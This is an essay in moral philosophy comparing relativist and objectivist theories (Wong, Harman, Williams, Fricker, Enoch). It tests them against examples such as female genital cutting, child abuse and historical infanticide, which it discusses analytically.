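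5. Within the limits, a group's own norms settle what is true for its members.

Because of human selfishness, for instance, a society can't rely on pure altruism, so any adequate morality must include some norm of returning good for good. Wong also argues that people need "effective agency", the ability to set priorities among their aims and act on them with a reasonable chance of success. This ability depends partly on self-esteem, which depends in turn on the people who raise a child. An adequate morality must therefore foster family relationships.

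Wong has a reason to reject any code that lets adults torment children for pleasure. Such treatment damages abilities that the children will need for the rest of their lives, so the code fails at one of its functions even if everyone approves of it.

The argument is weaker for children whom a society treats as outsiders. Rome lasted for centuries while giving slave children no protection from their owners, so cooperation evidently doesn't require every child to be safe. Wong can answer that a morality must also help individuals to flourish, including slave children. A critic may then ask why a morality has to serve everyone, since that requirement looks more like a moral ideal than a finding about what moralities do.

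Gowans doubts that moral ambivalence is common. Many people will call an opponent reasonable, but few become less sure of their own views. He suspects that ambivalence is more often a consequence of accepting Wong's theory than a reason to accept it. He thinks the theory doesn't need ambivalence, because the claim that human nature limits morality without determining it is plausible on its own.

### Wong's theory and genital cutting

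Wong uses female genital cutting and abortion to explore what his relativism implies in practice. He therefore treats cutting mainly as a question about how people with different moralities should deal with one another, whereas Kopelman and others had used it as a counterexample to relativism. He doesn't think people should simply leave each other alone, and the section before his discussion of cutting is titled "Why Normative Moral Relativism Cannot Be a Simple Matter of Letting Others Be".

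Wong's alternative is a value he calls accommodation. He argues that because some serious moral disagreements will never go away, every adequate morality must include a commitment to peaceful and non-coercive relations with people who disagree. Where possible, the two sides should also learn from one another, compromise and preserve their relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this isn't strictly an argument from relativism to tolerance, because it rests on the universal part of Wong's theory, the claim that every morality has to promote cooperation.

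Someone who applies these principles to cutting must first ask whether a morality that permits it stays within the limits. The answer may depend on the form of cutting. Infibulation endangers women and their babies in childbirth, so a morality that demands it seems to neglect basic physical needs. A ritual nick barely affects those needs, and a community that ranks belonging above bodily integrity could permit it for that reason.

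If the morality does pass, its opponents should look for a compromise, such as the Seattle hospital's plan to offer Somali girls a nick. They could also support initiations without cutting, as Rugiatu Turay does. Prison sentences are harder to defend as accommodation because they are coercive. But a girl who doesn't want to be cut is also a party to the disagreement, and leaving her parents free to coerce her isn't peaceful coexistence either.

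### Is a limited relativism still relativism?

Wong can say that his view is still relativist, because it allows two conflicting moral judgements to both be true. Suppose that "a son should give up his career if his parents need him at home" is true in a family-centred morality and false in a rights-centred one, and that both moralities are adequate. Wong's limits on what counts as an adequate morality exclude some others, but on his view no further fact settles which of these two is correct.

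A universalist can reply that Wong has described a single morality with flexible rules. Its general principles might require opposite actions in different circumstances, or permit either. Then the claim that societies may put family or career first, so long as they meet everyone's basic needs, would be true for everyone, and no truth would be relative. According to Gowans, Wong answers that the universal limits alone don't determine what people should do. Local priorities must settle the rest, and these are part of a morality's content, not the circumstances in which people apply it.

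Some philosophers who defend universal moral claims have reached similar positions. Philippa Foot held that some moral judgements are objectively true, including the judgement that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong, but that others may be true only by a society's standards, as judgements of beauty may be. Martha Nussbaum, who condemns genital cutting on universal grounds, has accepted that there may sometimes be more than one correct conception of a virtue, and that the details may depend on a community's practices.

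The universalist is right about the prohibition itself. If tormenting children violates limits that hold even in societies that approve of it, Wong's verdict is nearly the same as a realist's. He remains a relativist about the choices those limits leave open. Because he derives the limits from human needs and dispositions, he also doesn't have to suppose that the prohibition would apply to creatures with a very different nature.

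### Harman and people outside the agreement

Harman instead argues that morality arises when people "reach an implicit agreement" about their relations with one another (abstract of *Moral Relativism Defended*, 1975, on PhilPapers). They come to intend to behave in certain ways on the understanding that others intend the same.

Harman used this idea to explain why most people think it worse to harm someone than to refuse to help. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, whether rich or poor, strong or weak. The rich and strong would give more help than they received, so they agree only to a weaker rule about helping.

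In the 1978 paper, Harman adds the condition that a moral demand applies to someone only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because she is ignorant of relevant non-moral facts, has reasoned badly or has some mental defect. He argues that if someone morally ought to do something, she must have a reason to do it, and that her reasons depend on where sound reasoning would lead her from the aims and intentions she already has.

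Harman thinks it is a misuse of language to say that a professional killer *ought* not to kill if he is contented, knows all the facts, reasons well and cares nothing for his victims. We can still try to stop him and treat him as an enemy, but we can't claim that he has a reason to listen.

Not all mothers who arrange cutting are outside the agreement in this way. If a Gambian mother has her daughter cut because she thinks it makes childbirth easier, and would refuse if she knew the evidence, the demand not to cut already applies to her. It may not apply to Ahmadu, who knows the evidence. The Irish religious orders accepted a rule against sexual acts with children, even if many of their members understood it as a rule about purity. Harman can therefore say that abusers who accepted the rule did wrong.

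If an abuser sincerely accepted no rule against abuse, anyone who follows Harman could call him dangerous, imprison him and think the boys' suffering terrible, but could not judge that the abuse was wrong *of him*. Withholding that judgement would not make any child less safe, but it seems to exempt the worst people from a criticism that still applies to better ones.

Children are a further problem for Harman's account because they have nothing to bargain with. Parents who take part in the agreement will presumably insist on protection for their own children, but enslaved parents could not insist on anything. The account therefore explains well why Roman rules did not protect enslaved people's children, but it gives no reason within the agreement to object to those rules.

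A critic may suspect that Harman has assumed a universal moral rule, namely that people should follow the demands they accept. Harman replies that the only demand that has to apply to everybody is to be rational, which isn't a moral demand. Two rational people can start with different commitments and reason their way to different moralities.

### Williams and the distant past

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher who rejected the usual kinds of relativism, accepted one that applies only at a distance. He called our confrontation with another outlook *real* if a group of us could adopt it and live by it without deceiving ourselves or losing our hold on reality. In a *notional* confrontation, such as ours with the life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, we know about the outlook but have no way of living it. Williams thought that words like "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" were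 inappropriate in notional confrontations.

Inca child sacrifice fits Williams's description, since nobody today could sincerely live as an official who chose children to die at mountain shrines because the emperor was ill. Williams would think it pointless to call that official wicked, but he wouldn't say the sacrifice was right for the Incas. He made an exception for justice, which he thought people could assess in a past society as a whole without asking who was to blame. So he could have called the institution unjust.

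He did not extend this exemption to living customs. He thought relativism always comes too early or too late. Before two societies meet, neither has to judge the other, and once they have met "there is a new 'we' to be negotiated". Gambians and Norwegians vote in the same General Assembly, so they can't treat each other's views on genital cutting as they might treat a samurai's views on honour.

Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, argues that Williams' distinction between real and notional confrontations doesn't produce the results he wanted. Western liberals couldn't authentically live by the outlook of a Yemeni village, so their confrontation with it is notional even though it is in the present. They couldn't live as Victorians either, yet Williams was willing to judge the Victorians. Fricker also asks why our ability to adopt an outlook should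 determine whether we may judge it. Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, reinterprets what Williams meant by an outlook and holds that these criticisms aren't insurmountable. Fricker's question still seems hard to answer, because someone who can't imagine living as an Inca official can still understand that he had a thirteen-year-old girl killed.

Fricker is a relativist only about blame. She describes a schoolmaster a few decades ago who caned boys in moderation, took no pleasure in it and sincerely thought it right, as most people around him did. She judges the caning bad but thinks it would be inappropriate to blame him, because he could not have seen what was wrong with it through the ordinary moral thinking of his time. A colleague who saw that caning was brutal and carried on would be blameworthy.

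An Irish teacher who caned boys within the regulations might have the same excuse, but the men who hid sexual abuse don't, because they knew how parents and police would see it. Fricker's view also explains how someone can condemn a custom everywhere without condemning everyone who followed it, and it doesn't require relativism about right and wrong.

### Whose standard makes a practice right?

Wong and Harman both make moral truth depend on the norms or agreements of a group. Michele Moody-Adams argues in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* that cultures are mixtures of borrowed elements, full of contradictions and possibilities for change. If so, "cutting is right for the Mandinka" may have no definite meaning, because the Mandinka have no single view. Williams similarly observed in *Interlude* that the main issue may be whether to regard a group as a society at all or to treat its values as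 part of a larger group's. He gave Black Americans as an example.

Suppose that a girl in a practising community doesn't want to be cut, her mother is unsure and the elders insist. A relativist could choose between several standards:

- *The elders' standard.* They have authority in the community, but if their authority makes cutting right, anyone who challenges them is automatically mistaken.
- *The majority's standard.* The answer then depends on where one draws the boundary. Most people in the village may approve of cutting while most people in the country don't.
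- *Each person's own standard.* The girl, her mother and the elders can then all be right, but the relativist has given up the idea that morality is something a group shares.
- *The standard that the community's members would accept if they were well informed and reasoned carefully.* The elders can then be wrong about their own tradition, and a dissenter can be right.

The relativist's best answer is to judge a practice by what a community's well-informed members would conclude if they reasoned carefully from their own values. This allows a girl who opposes cutting to argue that her community already cares about its daughters' welfare, that cutting endangers it, and that the elders have misjudged what their own values require. It also gives no weight to a consensus that exists only because women are afraid to speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why the relativist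 should consult only the well-informed members of one community and not well-informed people everywhere. A relativist can reply that people reason from the values they have, so careful reasoning may lead different communities to different conclusions. How often that happens is uncertain, and if it never happened, the relativist's answer would be the same as a universalist's.

The girl's family might also remain divided after everyone had learned the facts and thought hard. Harman allows for the same kind of conflict within one person. Sophocles's Antigone buries her brother although the king has forbidden it. If she accepts both a morality that requires the burial and one that requires obedience, she does right in relation to one and wrong in relation to the other. A mother who accepts both the elders' code and the one she learned from a health worker is in the same position, and Harman's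 description of it, even if accurate, won't help her decide.

Gowans presses a similar point against Wong. His example is a few Confucian families living in the United States, where most people put more weight on individual choice. Wong wouldn't call their values mistaken, since they also belong to the Confucian tradition. But most people belong to several groups with conflicting values. If each person's combination of memberships produced its own moral truths, Wong's relativism would be close to the subjectivism he wants to avoid. Gowans thinks Wong still needs to explain what is morally true for people in this position.

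### If everyone approved

Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, tests whether a subject is objective with questions like whether torturing children would still be wrong if everybody came to approve of it. Top hats would be in fashion if we all wore them and thought them stylish, but smoking would still cause cancer even if we all thought it harmless. Enoch thinks that morality resembles the smoking case. Discrimination against women would still be wrong in a society where everyone accepted it, which is why a member of that society should want to change it.

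Philosophers with different theories answer the question about torture as follows:

| Theory | Would it be wrong? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Yes | Approval doesn't change what makes torture wrong |
| Agent relativism | No | The torturers' own standards decide |
| Appraiser relativism | Yes, when we say it | The speaker's standards decide, and we are the speakers |
| Wong's relativism | Yes, while human needs stay the same | No adequate morality could permit it |
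| Expressivism | Yes | We disapprove of torture in the imagined world too |

Only the agent relativist has to deny that torture would still be wrong in a world where people's standards permitted it. An appraiser relativist can say it would be wrong, because she applies our present standards to that world. An old riddle, which asks how many legs a dog has if you call its tail a leg, can be answered in the same way. The answer is four, because calling a tail a leg doesn't make it one. The people in the riddle use "leg" differently, but we answer using our own meaning of the word.

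The theories differ more clearly on whether the people in that world would be speaking the truth when they called torture right. A realist says no. An appraiser relativist has to say yes, because on that view the truth of a moral judgement depends on the standards of the person making it. Blackburn, as an expressivist, can say no, because calling their judgement true would mean agreeing with it, and he disapproves of torture.

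Harman recognises that relativists seem to endorse both sides of a dispute when they call both sides right. He answers with another comparison from physics. Newton's followers thought an object's mass was the same for every observer. Einstein showed that it isn't, but physicists still count a Newtonian's measurement as right if it is correct relative to the Newtonian's own frame of reference. Harman thinks we can call an absolutist's moral judgement right in the same limited sense, without adopting it ourselves. Many people will feel that when they say torture is wrong, they mean to reject the opposing view more fully than this account allows.

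Actual agreement can't show which of these theories is correct, because all of them are compatible with almost everyone condemning the torture of children. They differ about what would be true if people stopped condemning it, and counting the people who condemn it now doesn't test that. Enoch asks people to imagine the change, and their answers reveal what they take their moral judgements to mean. He accepts that this shows only that moral talk aspires to objectivity. Similarly, many religious believers would say that their doctrines would still be true if nobody believed them, but that doesn't make the doctrines true.

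Past customs don't provide the missing test either. In a letter, Hilarion told Alis to cast out a baby girl, at a time when most people around them tolerated this. Realists, agent relativists and expressivists can all accept what the letter says. A realist can say that he was wrong and didn't know it. An agent relativist can say that he did nothing wrong by the standards that applied to him. An expressivist can condemn what he did without claiming that he overlooked a fact.
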